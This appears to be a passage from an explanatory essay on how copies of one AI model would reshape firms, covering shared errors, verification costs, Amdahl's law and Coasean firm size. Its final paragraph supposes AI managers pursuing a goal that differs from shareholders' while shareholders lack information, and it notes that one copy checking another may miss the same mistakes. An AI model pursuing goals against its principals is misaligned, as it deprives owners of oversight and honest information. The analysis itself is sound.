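More thinking may not improve every decision, either. Farach cites a benchmark in which AI models had to choose how to proceed with a piece of work. They were right 62 percent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21 percent when finding it would take substantial further work. Varying how long two of the models could reason made little difference overall.

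### Shared errors

Copying makes shared errors worse, because copies of one model have had exactly the same training. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had thirty copies debate arithmetic problems, the copies were equivalent to fewer than two independent members. Hadfield and Koh point out that many companies may use the same model, in which case mistakes that would normally cancel out across the economy would happen everywhere at once. They compare this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in about 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

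Copies also have the same gaps in their skills. In the example of Imas and colleagues, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which gives more weight to the weaker skill. A firm of coders therefore has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, however many coders it employs. If half the staff are writers, both averages are 5, and the firm's competence is also 5. Two firms, each with three coders and three writers, produce about 165 units, compared with 59.5 for two firms of six coders.

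By the same reasoning, a varied group of people could outperform copies of an AI that is better than each of them on average. A company could instead combine several different AI models, but it would lose some of the benefit of shared weights, since one model can't use another's internal representations without some form of translation.

Identical workers do have the advantage of being quicker to correct. Once a developer fixes a fault in the model, every copy can have the fix the same day, whereas a ministry has to retrain its officials.

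### Checking the work

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that standard ways of connecting software will make it cheap to add another agent, so the decisive cost will be checking the results. In simplified form, the cost of checking a task that involves k agents is

k^g + q·k²

The first term is the work of checking each agent's part. It grows slowly, with g below 1, if the company can reuse the same tests. The second is the work of checking that the parts are consistent, and q measures how much they depend on each other.

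With g at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the two terms are 2 and 1.6 for four agents, but 10 and 1,000 for a hundred, so nearly all the effort goes into making the parts consistent. Klein and Wieczorek treat the squared term as a worst case, which a company could reduce by checking in stages or checking only a sample. They expect large groups of agents to work best where people can review or reverse the results, as with research and draft documents. A bank's main ledger is much harder, because every entry has to agree with the others.

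One copy can check another's work, but it may overlook the same mistakes. Tests that don't rely on the model's judgement are safer. At Bletchley Park, for example, codebreakers could reject a wrong Enigma setting because it produced nonsense. Business strategy has few tests like that, so a company could create a thousand copies of a strategist and still not know which of their plans to trust.

### Steps that must happen in order

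Even perfect cooperation can't divide work in which each step depends on the one before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and it applies equally well to copies of an AI. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and n copies divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than a single copy by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5 percent of a job can't be divided among copies, ten copies are 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred are 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. No number of copies can be 20 times as fast, so a job that takes one copy a hundred days will take at least five days however many copies work on it. These figures come from Amdahl's law, which doesn't include the time that the copies spend coordinating.

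Faster computers can shorten the sequential part if it consists of thinking, but they can do little to shorten a clinical trial in which doctors have to wait a year to see whether patients recover. An AI company might therefore finish the thinking for a new drug in a week and still need several years to bring it to market.

Amdahl's law limits how quickly copies can finish one job, but a thousand copies could still complete a thousand separate hundred-day projects in a hundred days. The gain depends on having enough worthwhile projects that don't overlap. If the copies think alike, they may choose the same research problems and try the same solutions, which would lower the exponent λ in Jones's model of research.

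### Larger firms or smaller ones

If AI made organizations cheaper to run, firms would not necessarily get bigger, because Coase's limit on firm size also depends on the cost of using the market. Suppose a company does a task itself because organizing it internally costs $10 and arranging for another company to do it costs $12. If AI lowers the internal cost to $5 and the cost of using the other company to $4, the company will buy from the other company, even though its internal cost has halved.

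Hadfield and Koh give several reasons to expect markets to become more concentrated. AI agents generate data as they work, and a company can use the data to improve all its agents, so its costs may keep falling as it grows. If skills from one industry are useful in others, the company could expand into many markets. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organizational costs can suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few large firms active in many industries. Hadfield and Koh caution that a large firm doesn't always have market power, and that market power doesn't always harm consumers.

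According to Imas and colleagues, Shahidi and colleagues speculated in a 2025 paper that AI agents could eliminate the costs of finding trading partners and writing contracts, leading to a "Coasean singularity". By Coase's reasoning, firms would then have less reason to do things themselves instead of buying from others.

Klein and Wieczorek predict that AI will lead to smaller firms in fields such as law, medicine and software, along with a few very large companies that run the systems connecting them. In these fields, knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. Klein and Wieczorek think AI will help large firms grow in logistics, manufacturing and other fields where methods are more stable. They have not tested these predictions, and they disclose that they founded a company that builds software for this kind of business.

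Early evidence is consistent with firms becoming smaller, but it counts only people. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which start-ups built around AI employed 25 percent fewer people than similar start-ups. But a company with thirty employees and ten thousand AI agents may produce as much as a large firm. Imas and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much computing power firms rent as well as how many people they employ.

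Copying AI workers would help one firm overtake its rivals only if they couldn't copy the same workers. Two companies that rent the same model can get equally able workers at the same price. Patel expects companies to rely instead on data and specialized knowledge that their competitors can't get, such as a carmaker's records of millions of hours of driving.

Patel doubts that one firm would inevitably take over the whole economy. Following Gwern, he argues that a company's plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. A company that made nearly everything itself and had no serious competitors could keep improving by its own measures while its products became less useful to customers. Better planning would not reveal the problem if the company were pursuing the wrong goal.

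He also expects conflict between managers and shareholders to worsen, even if conflicts inside the company disappear. The AI managers would know almost everything about the business, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. If the managers' shared goal differed from the shareholders', there might be no employee with a different view to warn the shareholders.
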